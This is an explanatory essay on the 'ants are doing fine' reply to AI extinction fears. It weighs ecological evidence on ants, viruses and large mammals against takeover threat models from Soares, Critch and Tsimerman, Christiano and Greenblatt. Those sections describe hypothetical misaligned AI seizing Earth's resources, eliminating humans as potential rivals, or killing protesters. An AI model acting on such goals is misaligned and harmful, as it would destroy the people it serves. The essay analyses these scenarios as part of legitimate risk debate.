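# The "ants are doing fine" argument about superintelligence

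## What the argument says and what it answers

The "ants are doing fine" argument is a reply to the claim that an AI much smarter than people would wipe humanity out. Its proponents point out that humans are far smarter than ants, yet the world is still full of ants, and conclude that people could go on living beside a far smarter machine. Computer scientists, bloggers and forum commenters have made versions of it, mostly in response to an analogy that people worried about AI often use, in which a builder destroys an anthill without bearing the ants any ill will. The analogy and the reply both depend on the ideas of superintelligence and indifference.

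### Superintelligence and indifference

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* reports it as any mind that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The phrase "virtually all" excludes narrow systems, such as a chess program that beats every living player. The topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a superintelligence as vastly exceeding "any human", not just the average person. In the debate about ants, then, a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking.

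Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, takes the term "superintelligence" to imply that no human could spot a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the one it has chosen. The machine need not be omnipotent, and Arbital allows that it might fail to estimate exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. The definition matters because people often try to be reassuring by suggesting something the machine could do instead of harming humans. If the alternative serves the machine's goals even slightly worse, pointing it out won't change the machine's plan unless the machine also cares what happens to humans.

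Indifference means giving a creature's welfare no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. Suppose an engineer scores each possible dam site as *P* + *w* × *A*, where *P* is how well the site serves the project and *A* is how well the local ants would fare. A negative *w* is malice, a positive *w* is care, and *w* = 0 is indifference, so the ants' welfare doesn't affect an indifferent engineer's choice. If the best site has an anthill on it and the next best costs one dollar more, the engineer drowns the ants to save the dollar. The ants live if the best site has no anthill. Indifference alone therefore doesn't determine whether the ants survive, since that depends on where the best site lies.

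### The anthill

The physicist Stephen Hawking used the dam example in October 2015, in answers to Reddit users that Max Tegmark reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). A teacher of AI had complained that the press made Hawking sound like a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed, and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He wrote that it is "too bad for the ants" if there is an anthill in the valley that a hydroelectric project will flood, even though the person in charge probably doesn't hate ants.

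Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told nearly the same story to the columnist David Pogue, who published it in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, since Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. Tegmark added a step at the start, asking Pogue whether he would stamp on an ant on the sidewalk just for kicks. Pogue said no, and Tegmark then brought in the power plant and the anthill in the flood zone. In his view, the ants die because their goals are not aligned with the engineer's and the engineer has more power. By starting with the sidewalk question, Tegmark had already granted what the reassurance later presents as new, that people do not go around killing ants for being stupid.

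In the same exchange, a biologist questioned why an AI would compete for resources at all. Species do so because evolution selected them to reproduce, the biologist wrote, and an AI need not be built that way. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the point that survival and more resources help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI would probably seek both, and some of those resources could be ones that people were using.

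Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for some twenty years, uses the example of a skyscraper built where an ant heap used to be. Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes him from a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein: "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". Newport, a computer scientist, objects to an earlier step in Yudkowsky's case, saying that he never explains how anyone would succeed in building a superintelligence. People who appeal to the survival of ants accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence will be built, but deny that it would be so bad for humans.

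### The reassurance

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on long short-term memory, an influential type of neural network, gave a plain version of the argument in 2017. When an interviewer from the consultancy BCG asked him whether real superintelligence might be dangerous, he answered, in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that AIs will become much smarter than humans but that this is no reason for fear. He said that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than them, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans and far outnumber them. He argued that beings are interested mainly in their own kind, with whom they can compete or collaborate, which would mean that only near-equals have much to fear from one another.

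Schmidhuber repeated the point that December in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), this time with frogs. He expected AIs to study humans closely for a while and then emigrate to space, where he said a billion times more sunlight is available than reaches Earth. When the interviewer asked whether humans could die out as the Neanderthals did, he said no, because being smarter than frogs doesn't make anyone want to exterminate them. He then added that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they didn't know about. This concession is awkward for him because Hawking, Tegmark and Yudkowsky also don't think the machine would want to exterminate anyone, and are afraid it would do so by accident.

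The phrase about ants doing fine comes from the discussion of Grace (2023). Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had written about the retort "we don't trade with ants", which people use against the hope that an advanced AI would trade with humanity. One commenter wrote that ants are "actually doing just fine" and that human civilization had hardly been an existential threat to them. When pressed for evidence, the commenter conceded that the remark was based largely on a yard in Northern Virginia, where the ant population had looked fairly steady for thirty years. Elsewhere, a forum commenter has made the related point that humans have never tried to kill all the ants, and kill them only where they are inconvenient.

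World of Weird Things' *When machines won't need us anymore* (2025) gives a more recent version of the argument, without the numbers. It describes a machine that becomes self-aware, finds humans "about as consequential to it as ants are to us", and withdraws to pursue its own projects. The blog presents this as a hypothetical and gives no probability. The machine in Yudkowsky's skyscraper example is just as indifferent to people, but it has a use for the land they live on.

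### The premises

In interviews and comment threads the argument usually takes a sentence or two. Written out, it needs three premises:

1. Humans are to ants roughly as a superintelligence would be to humans.
2. Ants are doing fine.
3. What kept ants safe beside humans would also keep humans safe beside a superintelligence.

Therefore, humans would be fine beside a superintelligence.

Much of the debate accepts premise 1, which entered with the anthill analogy. The investor Brad Feld stated it almost as an equation in *Ants and the Superintelligence* (2016), and Hawking expected a gap wider than the one between people and snails. The word "roughly" is open to dispute, because humans can talk to the machine and would have built it, whereas no ant ever talked to a human or designed one. But someone who rejects premise 1 on those grounds loses both the anthill warning and the reassurance that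 ants are doing fine. Any case for safety would then have to rest on humans' ability to talk to the machine and design it, not on the survival of ants.

Premise 2 is partly a matter of counting ants and partly a matter of what "fine" means.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which its advocates are least likely to state. The survival of ants so far supports a prediction about humans only if whatever kept the ants alive would be present again. Similarly, if a village has never flooded because it stands on a hill, its record is no evidence that a village in the valley is safe. Schmidhuber offers causes, namely the lack of shared goals and the abundance of resources in space. The commenter from Virginia offered none in the remark about ants.

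### Three meanings of "fine"

Someone who says that ants are fine may mean that the kind survives, with at least some members of the species or larger group still alive. They may instead mean that the members survive, so that nobody kills or drives out the ants or colonies alive now. A still more demanding claim is that ants control their own future, so that what happens to them depends to some real extent on their own choices and not on what someone stronger wants.

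Suppose the valley to be flooded by Hawking's dam has one anthill, and the surrounding hills have several hundred colonies of the same species. When the engineers flood the valley, the colony there drowns. A defender of the reassurance says that ants are doing fine, meaning ants as a group, while Hawking says "too bad for the ants," meaning the colony in the valley. They don't disagree about the facts, since both accept that the colony is dead, the species is in no danger and the engineers meant no harm.

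Neither remark addresses control. The colonies in the hills had no say over the first dam and will have none over a second. Feld's essay, which doesn't argue for either side, illustrates this with examples: riding a bicycle over an anthill, calling the exterminator about a line of ants in the kitchen, and coexisting peacefully with ants on forty acres. He writes that to an ant, humans are "giant exogenous forces" that it can neither picture nor communicate with. He adds that the ant may even benefit from humans until they change its world, by accident or on purpose. The ants on the forty acres remain alive and undisturbed for as long as the owner has no other plans for the land.

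The two sides do disagree about which ants humanity resembles. Schmidhuber compares humanity with all the ants on Earth, while Hawking compares it with the colony in the valley. Which comparison fits depends on how much of the area where humans live the machine's projects would cover, not on how many ants there are. A project on the scale of a planet would leave humans no refuge.

People also set a higher standard for humanity doing fine than for ants doing fine. If a catastrophe killed 99 percent of a population of eight billion, the species would survive comfortably with 80 million people, but nobody would call humanity fine. In one forum dispute over the moral standing of ants, a participant argued that worth lies in individuals, because each has experiences and a collective such as "ants" has none. People can reject survival as the standard without holding that view. A participant in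 the discussion of Grace's post cared a great deal about humanity as a whole, but still considered a few survivors in a bunker a near-total loss of what the future could have held.

It is hard to say what the more demanding senses of "doing fine" would require for ants. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer discusses a similar puzzle in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, arguing that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. Even if a colony had the engineers' full attention, it would still need to tell them what a good outcome was. It is much easier to check whether ants survive as a kind, which may be one reason the reassurance so often relies on survival.

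Premise 2 is most plausible in that sense. If it means that the members survive, it is false of every colony under the reservoir, and if it means that ants have control, it is false of ants near people generally. The argument is valid only if it keeps one meaning throughout, and if that meaning is survival of the kind, the conclusion is that some humans would remain alive.

### What the argument would establish

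If all three premises hold in that sense, the survival of ants refutes the idea that a much more intelligent agent always exterminates less intelligent ones, since one surviving group is a counterexample. It also counts against the view that human extinction is certain once a superintelligence exists.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, can sound like such people, but they disclaim certainty. The thesis of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, as Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* reports. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, which is a fair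 warning even if a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. They think everyone's death is overwhelmingly more likely than survival, and expect the machine to use up the Earth's resources for some other goal. Their companion page to the fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, adds that an AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount". A reader could accept everything Schmidhuber says about ants up to premise 3 and still put the chance of extinction at 90 percent.

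Some reasons to doubt extinction don't depend on the ant analogy. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk, who thought the most common objection there was that killing nearly all humans is incredibly difficult. Large populations already live in remote and harsh places, and an AI might not bother to hunt down people who posed no threat. Those people would still have to live with the side effects of a machine industry that could grow exponentially around them. As in the anthill example, they could escape extinction and still be far from safe.

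The reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also found the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone unsure about all three can still have no grounds for confidence that people would be all right. The commenter who thought ants were doing just fine seems to have recognized this. The commenter guessed that there are far fewer possible outcomes in which an AI kills everyone than in which it helps or ignores people, but still wanted safety work to continue, and compared it to paying for insurance on a car or home that had never been seriously damaged.

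## What humans have done to ants, bacteria and other species

Ants still exist, but it is harder to say how many there are, whether their numbers are falling, and whether other species have fared as well.

### Ants

Schmidhuber said that ants far outnumber humans and weigh about as much in total. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, tested such claims by pooling 489 earlier field studies. For ants on the ground, they used leaf-litter samples because these give the number of ants per square metre. They multiplied the average density in each biome, such as tropical forest or savanna, by the biome's area, then added estimates for ants in trees and ants that stay in the nest. The total was almost 20 quadrillion (20 × 10¹⁵) ants, give or take 5 quadrillion, which is about two and a half million for every person.

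Schmidhuber was therefore right about the numbers but probably wrong about the weight. Schultheiss and colleagues put the biomass of ants at about 12 million tonnes of carbon, a fifth of human biomass. Popular science writers have often repeated the claim that ants weigh as much as humans in total, but even the estimates of Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, two ecologists cited for it, range from 2.5 to 25 million tonnes. A more recent estimate reached 70 million, but its ant data came from just two studies in unusually ant-rich rainforests.

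Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) separately estimated, in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, that ants living outside trees have a total dry weight of about 25 million tonnes, with a range of 10 to 50 million. Carbon makes up about half of dry weight, so this is also about 12 million tonnes of carbon. Both teams warn that the data are patchy. For example, Schultheiss and colleagues left out ants that live entirely underground, and they think the true number is considerably higher.

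The argument depends more on whether ant numbers are rising or falling than on how much ants weigh in total, and a single count can't show that. Schultheiss and colleagues offer their count as a baseline for later comparisons. They note that a growing number of local studies report alarming declines in land insects, though some findings conflict with this. Nobody has a reliable figure for how the world's ant population has changed since humans came to dominate the land. Part of the difficulty, Rosenberg and colleagues explain, is that most insect surveys can track a rise or fall at one site but don't measure how many insects live there.

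Fiji is an exception because researchers there used genomes to estimate past ant populations. A shrinking population loses genetic variety, so the genomes of living or recently collected animals carry traces of how large their population used to be. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, sequenced thousands of ants from across the islands and reconstructed each species' population history. They found that 79 percent of the endemic species, those that live nowhere else, are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the past 300 years. Fiji has 88 endemic ant species, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026), so about 70 are in decline.

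Meanwhile, the ants that reached Fiji recently are expanding. An editor's summary of the Fiji study in the journal *Science* suggests that they resist disturbance better because they are less particular about habitat and other needs. Among the endemic ants, sensitivity to habitat disturbance best predicted decline. The evidence for a human cause is circumstantial, and the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers cannot pinpoint the exact cause. But the steepest declines coincide with European contact, global trade and modern farming.

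There are more than 15,700 named species and subspecies of ants, and the total number of ants can hold steady while a few hardy species replace many others. A visitor to Fiji could therefore see plenty of ants and conclude that they were doing fine there, even if many species had declined. Humanity is one species, so its survival is more like the survival of one particular ant species, which is a much harder standard to meet than the survival of the whole ant family.

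### Bacteria and two viruses

Some people make the same argument with bacteria, which are even further below humans in intelligence. Earth has something like 10³⁰ bacterial cells. They live in soil, seawater, hot springs and rock kilometres underground. A human body contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones. Some kinds can divide every 20 minutes when food is plentiful, and at that rate one survivor could have a billion descendants in ten hours.

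Bacteria have survived humans largely because humans can't get rid of them. A hospital can sterilise a scalpel, but no one could sterilise the oceans and the Earth's crust, and doing that would destroy the soil life that human food depends on. The survival of bacteria is therefore poor evidence of how a powerful agent treats weak creatures that it can remove.

We don't know whether every kind of bacterium has survived. Our World in Data's *Number of species evaluated for their level of extinction risk* (2026) notes that the Red List, the main international register of extinction risk, doesn't accept micro-organisms, which is why many fungi and protists are missing from it. A bacterium that lived only in the dodo's gut would have died out unnoticed when the dodo did.

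Humans have deliberately eradicated two viral diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle, though many biologists don't count viruses as living things. The World Health Organization launched an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. International agencies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011. Both viruses still exist in laboratory stocks.

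Millions of people were catching smallpox every year when the eradication campaign began. But the virus had no host other than humans, and vaccination gave lasting protection. Health workers vaccinated the people around each outbreak until the virus could no longer spread, so they didn't have to find and destroy every particle. Rinderpest had more hosts, including wild buffalo and antelope, but it depended mainly on cattle, which veterinarians could vaccinate.

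These campaigns show that humans do sometimes exterminate things far simpler than themselves. They also show that huge numbers give little protection to something that depends on one condition an opponent can take away. They don't show that humans could do the same to bacteria, most of which don't need a human or cow to live in. They are also weak evidence about the effects of indifference, since people attacked both viruses because the diseases were doing terrible harm.

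### Mammals, birds and the rest

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) updated its Red List on December 3, 2026. The list now covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 (28 percent) are threatened with extinction, according to Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026). This percentage cannot be extended to all life, because only about 7.5 percent of known plants and animals had been formally assessed in 2025, according to Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025). Arthropods, which include insects and make up three-quarters of animal species, remain barely studied.

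Birds give a fairer picture because experts have assessed every species. In the October 2025 update, IUCN listed 11.5 percent of the 11,185 bird species as threatened. Most bird species are therefore in no immediate danger of extinction, but 61 percent have declining populations, up from 44 percent in 2016. The most common cause is habitat loss from farming and logging.

Large mammals have done much worse, and their losses began long before farming. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large animals disappeared around the end of the last ice age. Scientists have argued for decades over whether hunters or a changing climate killed them. Our World in Data points out that the extinctions followed people from continent to continent, when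 there were probably fewer than five million humans.

Genomes offer another way to test the two explanations. If climate or chance had killed off some large animals, the survivors might have flourished with less competition. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the population histories of 139 living large species and finds that 91 percent of them declined, with the largest species declining most. The declines became widespread on every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than changes in climate. The researchers estimate that the total biomass of large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years.

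Wild mammals have continued to decline. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science, while humans and their domesticated mammals weigh 1.1 billion. Figures for the more distant past are less certain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty in estimates for the time before humans.

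Kenya's rangelands show the change at a smaller scale. *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that the numbers of 18 common wild species there fell by an average of 68 percent between 1977 and 2016, while sheep and goats increased by 76 percent. These trends are consistent with livestock displacing wildlife, which can happen without any hostility from herders toward the wild animals. But they don't prove that it happened, and cattle numbers fell over the same period.

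The Red List has classed all seven species of non-human great ape, humanity's closest living relatives, as endangered or critically endangered. People clear their forests, hunt them and pass diseases to them. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* reports that the spread of gun hunting there threatens tree-dwelling primates in general.

### How fast species are dying out

Biologists measure extinction in losses per million species-years. A rate of 100 means that 100 out of a million species would die out each year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites estimates of 150 to 260 for the past 500 years, against a natural background of 0.1 to 1. Recorded mammal extinctions give a lower rate of 27, based on 80 losses from about 5,800 species in roughly 520 years, but that is still at least 27 times the background rate.

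The biologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens dispute that such numbers show a mass extinction is under way. In a 2025 study of 912 plant and animal species that died out over the past 500 years, they found that extinctions had slowed in many groups and that most past losses came from invasive species on islands (University of Arizona, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). The main threat today is habitat destruction, so they think past losses are an unsafe basis for predicting future ones. In a companion study, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera (the groups one level above species) lost in 500 years. Most were mammals and birds, and one was an amphibian genus.

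Other researchers think the record misses many extinctions. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species that went extinct or extinct in the wild over 520 years, but treats it as certain that many more extinctions have gone unrecorded, especially among small invertebrates that few people study. Both sides could be right about their own evidence, because recorded extinctions can slow down while many others go unrecorded.

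The slowdown in extinctions helps the reassuring side a little, because it counts against the idea that a dominant species must destroy the others at an ever faster pace. But extinctions may have slowed partly because the most vulnerable island species are already gone, and Saban and Wiens do not claim that the remaining species are safe. Wiens also warns that past extinctions "do not reflect current and future threats", so the slowdown may not continue.

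Some species have recovered. The number of mature sei whales rose from about 15,000 in the mid-1970s to about 45,000 today, as Nitnaware (2026) reports in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, although the population may still be 50 to 70 percent below its 1956 level. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, died out in the wild in the 1970s, but thanks to captive breeding more than 1,200 adults now live there. In October 2025 the IUCN moved 20 species to lower categories of risk, according to Mongabay's *20 animal species on the road to recovery* (2025). The whale and the oryx recovered after people stopped killing them or deliberately brought them back, which is evidence that humans can reverse the effects of their dominance, at least where they want to.

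### Which species die out, and how humans compare

Large animals are at greater risk partly because they need more food and space and are worth hunting. They also tend to breed slowly. An orangutan mother, for example, typically waits seven or eight years between births. Suppose a population can grow by at most 2 percent a year and hunters take 3 percent. The net loss of about 1 percent a year would be hard for hunters to notice, but it leaves 37 percent of the animals after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries. A few million people with spears could have driven a species extinct this way without meaning to.

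A small range also puts a species in danger, because one new predator or one cleared forest can harm every member. Island species are the standard example. BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) singles out trees found only on tropical islands as particularly at risk.

Humans resemble mammoths far more than ants in body size and rate of reproduction. Biologists often define megafauna as animals heavier than about 45 kilograms, and most adult humans weigh more than that. Humans also breed slowly. Even when world population growth peaked in the 1960s, it was only about 2 percent a year.

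Humans look much safer when judged by range and numbers. There are more than eight billion of them, on every continent, and they can change their diet, build shelters and invent tools when conditions change. No large wild animal comes close. This helps them survive a drought, a new disease or a local war. But large numbers alone did not save the passenger pigeon. North America had billions of these birds in the nineteenth century, and after decades of commercial hunting and forest clearance the last one died in a zoo in 1914. It is harder to judge from the animal record how much inventiveness would protect humans, because no species they displaced was nearly as inventive, except perhaps other kinds of human.

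### Why the example is ants

The argument depends on choosing ants as the example. "Humans are much smarter than mammoths, and mammoths are doing fine" has the same form, but its factual premise is false because mammoths are extinct. Ants are small, breed quickly and live on almost all the land, traits that help a group survive beside humans.

This can happen without dishonesty, because people think of animals they can see, and they can't see extinct ones. The commenter who judged ants by thirty years in Northern Virginia could not have noticed the loss of a species that vanished before then. Even the Fiji study has this limitation, since an ant species that died out before anyone collected it left no specimen to sequence.

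A fairer test would pick species without knowing their fate. A bird species chosen at random from those alive in 1500 would probably still exist, which supports the "ants are doing fine" argument. A large mammal species chosen at random from those alive 100,000 years ago would be less likely to have survived, and if it had, its population would very likely have shrunk. Neither sample settles what a machine would do to people. But if body size and slow breeding matter, the large mammals, which have suffered most, are the better comparison.

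### Are only near-equals in danger?

Schmidhuber's claim that beings are mainly interested in their own kind may answer the mammoth example. On this view, humans have little to fear from a superintelligence, just as ants have more to fear from other ants than from people.

The fate of other kinds of human fits the idea. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. The Denisovans of Asia and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia also died out. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate, disease and small populations each contributed. Modern humans also interbred with Neanderthals and Denisovans, so some Neanderthal and Denisovan genes survive. The endangered great apes don't add support, because people don't clear forests out of rivalry with orangutans.

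Humans have endangered many species far below them, so a creature need not be nearly humanity's equal to be at risk. *Are we witnessing Earth's sixth mass extinction?* reports that most of the extinctions Saban and Wiens studied were of island species, particularly molluscs and vertebrates. Rats, pigs and goats that people brought to islands such as Hawaii devastated native species that had evolved without them. The IUCN's first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels and snails, which are no more humanity's equals than ants are, covered 5,586 species. It found 44 percent of them threatened and 4 percent already extinct, compared with 0.4 percent of other freshwater animals, according to Tierwelt. The biggest dangers to them are pollution and the extraction of water, especially for farming.

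A weaker version of the claim, that animals more like humans have been in greater danger, may be true. Wiens and Saban found that mammals and birds account for most of the lost genera, while losses among the assessed arthropods were rare. But mammals and birds are also larger on average than insects and much better studied, and either difference could produce the same pattern. Even if the pattern is real, it means only that species less like humans are safer on average, and any particular one could still be in danger.

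Humans were not competing for anything with the native *Partula* tree snails of Tahiti and its neighbouring islands. In the 1970s officials there released a predatory snail from Florida to control the giant African snail, which was eating crops. The predator ate the *Partula* snails instead, and within about two decades most of their species had disappeared from the wild.

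## Why ants survived, and whether the same reasons would protect humans

Ants have survived alongside people because wiping them out would be very expensive, their nests contain almost nothing people want, they depend on the same air, water and soil as people do, and they have never threatened human control of anything. Premise 3 of the argument is that what kept ants safe would also keep humans safe, so testing it means checking whether each of these reasons applies to humans.

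### The cost of killing them all

In 1957 the US government began treating the southern states with insecticide to eradicate the red imported fire ant, a South American species with a painful sting. The campaign ran into the 1970s and killed a good deal of other wildlife, but it failed, and fire ants now occupy more of the country than they did when it began. Their colonies are small and mostly underground, and a few survivors can repopulate a district. Most of the thousands of other ant species bother no one, so people have had little reason to try to eradicate them.

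Humans would be easier to find than ants. They are large, they gather in cities, and they eat food from farms that satellites can see. Living somewhere remote would help only against a machine that hunts people, and most of Tahiti's *Partula* snail species died out without anyone hunting them.

Unlike snails, people can resist, and Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that they would and so are unlikely to die passively while machine industry expands around them. This isn't much comfort, because he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between.

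### What an anthill is worth

The ants that live outside trees have a total dry mass of 25 million tonnes. If they burned about as well as dry wood, at 20 gigajoules a tonne, they would yield half an exajoule (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The world uses 633 exajoules a year (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*), so the ants would power it for about seven hours, ignoring the work of collecting them.

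Human bodies are not worth much more. Humanity weighs about five times as much as the ants, so it would last a day and a half. This weakens the literal reading of Yudkowsky's well-known line that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". But people use far more than the matter in their bodies. They farm nearly half of the world's habitable land and rely on its rivers, mines and power stations, while an ant colony can live on a patch of ground and whatever food it finds there. The overlap in resources would therefore be much larger between people and a machine seeking energy and materials than between ants and people.

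### Air, water and soil

When people keep the air breathable and the soil fertile for themselves, ants benefit too. A machine doesn't eat or breathe, and oxygen and moisture corrode its metal parts. Its processors can run at temperatures that would kill a person. A cool planet would still help it, since cool surroundings carry heat away from equipment, but it could tolerate many conditions that humans couldn't.

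Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how this difference could kill nearly everyone. In their scenario, robots become the main producers and consumers in the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines gets worse. People protest, but they no longer have economic or political power, and most of them starve within a few years of the end of farming. Critch and Tsimerman class this outcome as unintentional, though machines in the scenario also kill violent protesters as pests. The paper presents the scenario as a possibility to avoid and doesn't say how likely it is.

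### The displacement argument

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives a short version of the reply that he and Yudkowsky make to people who expect a superintelligence to leave humanity alone. He assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to people and argues as follows:

1. More energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the AI will want more of both.
2. The AI doesn't have to choose between the Earth and the rest of the solar system. It can take both, and it will use the Earth's living matter if doing so yields more energy than it costs.
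3. Taking the Sun's energy would be enough to kill everyone anyway. If the AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a huge swarm of collectors that captures its light, the Earth freezes.
4. People who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might be a serious rival. Killing them is easier than guarding against that.

On the second step, Soares says from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day. This is roughly right for land, where plants hold about a week's worth of sunlight. That is tiny compared with the billions of years of sunlight still to come, but any gain is enough reason for an indifferent agent to burn the biosphere.

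The fourth step has no parallel among ants, which can't build anything that would compete with humans. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop a way to train AI on human feedback, disputed the step's importance in the comments on Soares's post. He estimated that even a moderately advanced machine civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every living person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

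That seems right for a machine that already controls the world. An AI that is still fighting for control is more dangerous, and Christiano thinks a weak one might kill many people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. He considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. One AI could win a much larger share by moving a few days faster, even though the machines as a whole would gain almost nothing. He also thinks the by-products of rapid industry are more likely to ruin the climate than a Dyson sphere is to freeze people.

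MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, includes this kind of damage in its statement of the argument. It warns that heat and waste from self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, even if the AI had nothing to fear from people, and it compares humans to the crabgrass on a construction site. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the 2025 book makes the same point with orangutans.

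Some people who are much less pessimistic still accept that humans would die if AIs indifferent to them took over. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction at only about 25 percent if misaligned AIs take over. But he agrees that if these AIs held all the power and had no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. His estimate is lower because he doubts that they would lack any such motive.

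### Cows and horses

There are about 1.5 billion cattle, and people don't intend to get rid of them. Soares thinks this is largely because nobody yet knows how to turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and he thinks the number of cows might collapse if they succeed. Being useful has also helped cattle as a species more than it has helped individual cattle, since farmers send most beef cattle to slaughter within their first few years.

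Horses have already lost most of their usefulness to people. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors had taken over their work. Soares says that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. He thinks an AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but that nobody knows how to build one. The example fits the argument well because no one had anything against horses, though horses also survived comfortably as a species.

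### Whether a superintelligence would want the same things

Readers of the 2025 book debated the ant comparison in a forum thread that year. The reader who started the thread found the book's title more extreme than its contents, which seemed to show only that humans would end up on the margins. This reader wrote that ants can't possibly be the most efficient use of the energy they consume, yet people leave them alone because ants and people live such different lives. The reader argued that an AI about as clever as humans might compete with them for resources, but a vastly superior one would probably use different resources and would find it easier to leave most things as they are than to replace them.

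One commenter replied that ants need very little, while modern humans need a great deal. If machines took the oil fields and other concentrated sources of energy and left people the firewood, industry and modern farming would fail and perhaps 90 percent of people would starve. The same commenter asked what different resources a superintelligence would use. Ants live on organic matter, and humans also use fossil fuels, nuclear power and sunlight, but a superintelligence would need a source nobody has thought of. The sceptic answered that a superhuman mind might well find one, and that people can harvest solar power without competing with ants.

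Another commenter argued that people leave anthills alone mainly because they can't yet do much with them. An anthill contains carbon and silicon, which both have uses in computing, and better technology would make it worth collecting. On this view, more things become worth taking as technology progresses. The sceptic thought technological progress might instead help a powerful being choose more precisely what to touch.

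Human history partly supports both sides. Uranium ore was of little use until the twentieth century, and it became valuable without replacing anything, since the world burns far more coal today than it did in 1900. That favours the idea that new technology adds new wants to the old ones. But the world's total farmland stopped growing around 2000, and harvests have risen by around half since then, so more capable farmers didn't need more land. They didn't give back much of the land they already had, though, and a superintelligence that followed the same pattern could take a great deal before it stopped.

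### One dollar per atom

The commenter who wanted to turn anthills into computers supported the point with a sum. A superintelligent economy would grow by at least 33 percent a year, the commenter claimed, and would therefore be worth one dollar for every atom in the solar system in less than 300 years. The time this takes is

years = ln(*N* / *Y*) / ln(1.33),

where *N* is the number of atoms and *Y* is the world's yearly output today, about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ dollars. The Earth has about 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms, which gives about 290 years. The solar system has about 10⁵⁷, nearly all of them in the Sun, which gives about 350. Leaving out the Sun brings this down only to about 320. The commenter's figure is therefore correct for the Earth and too low for the solar system, though an error of fifty years hardly affects the point.

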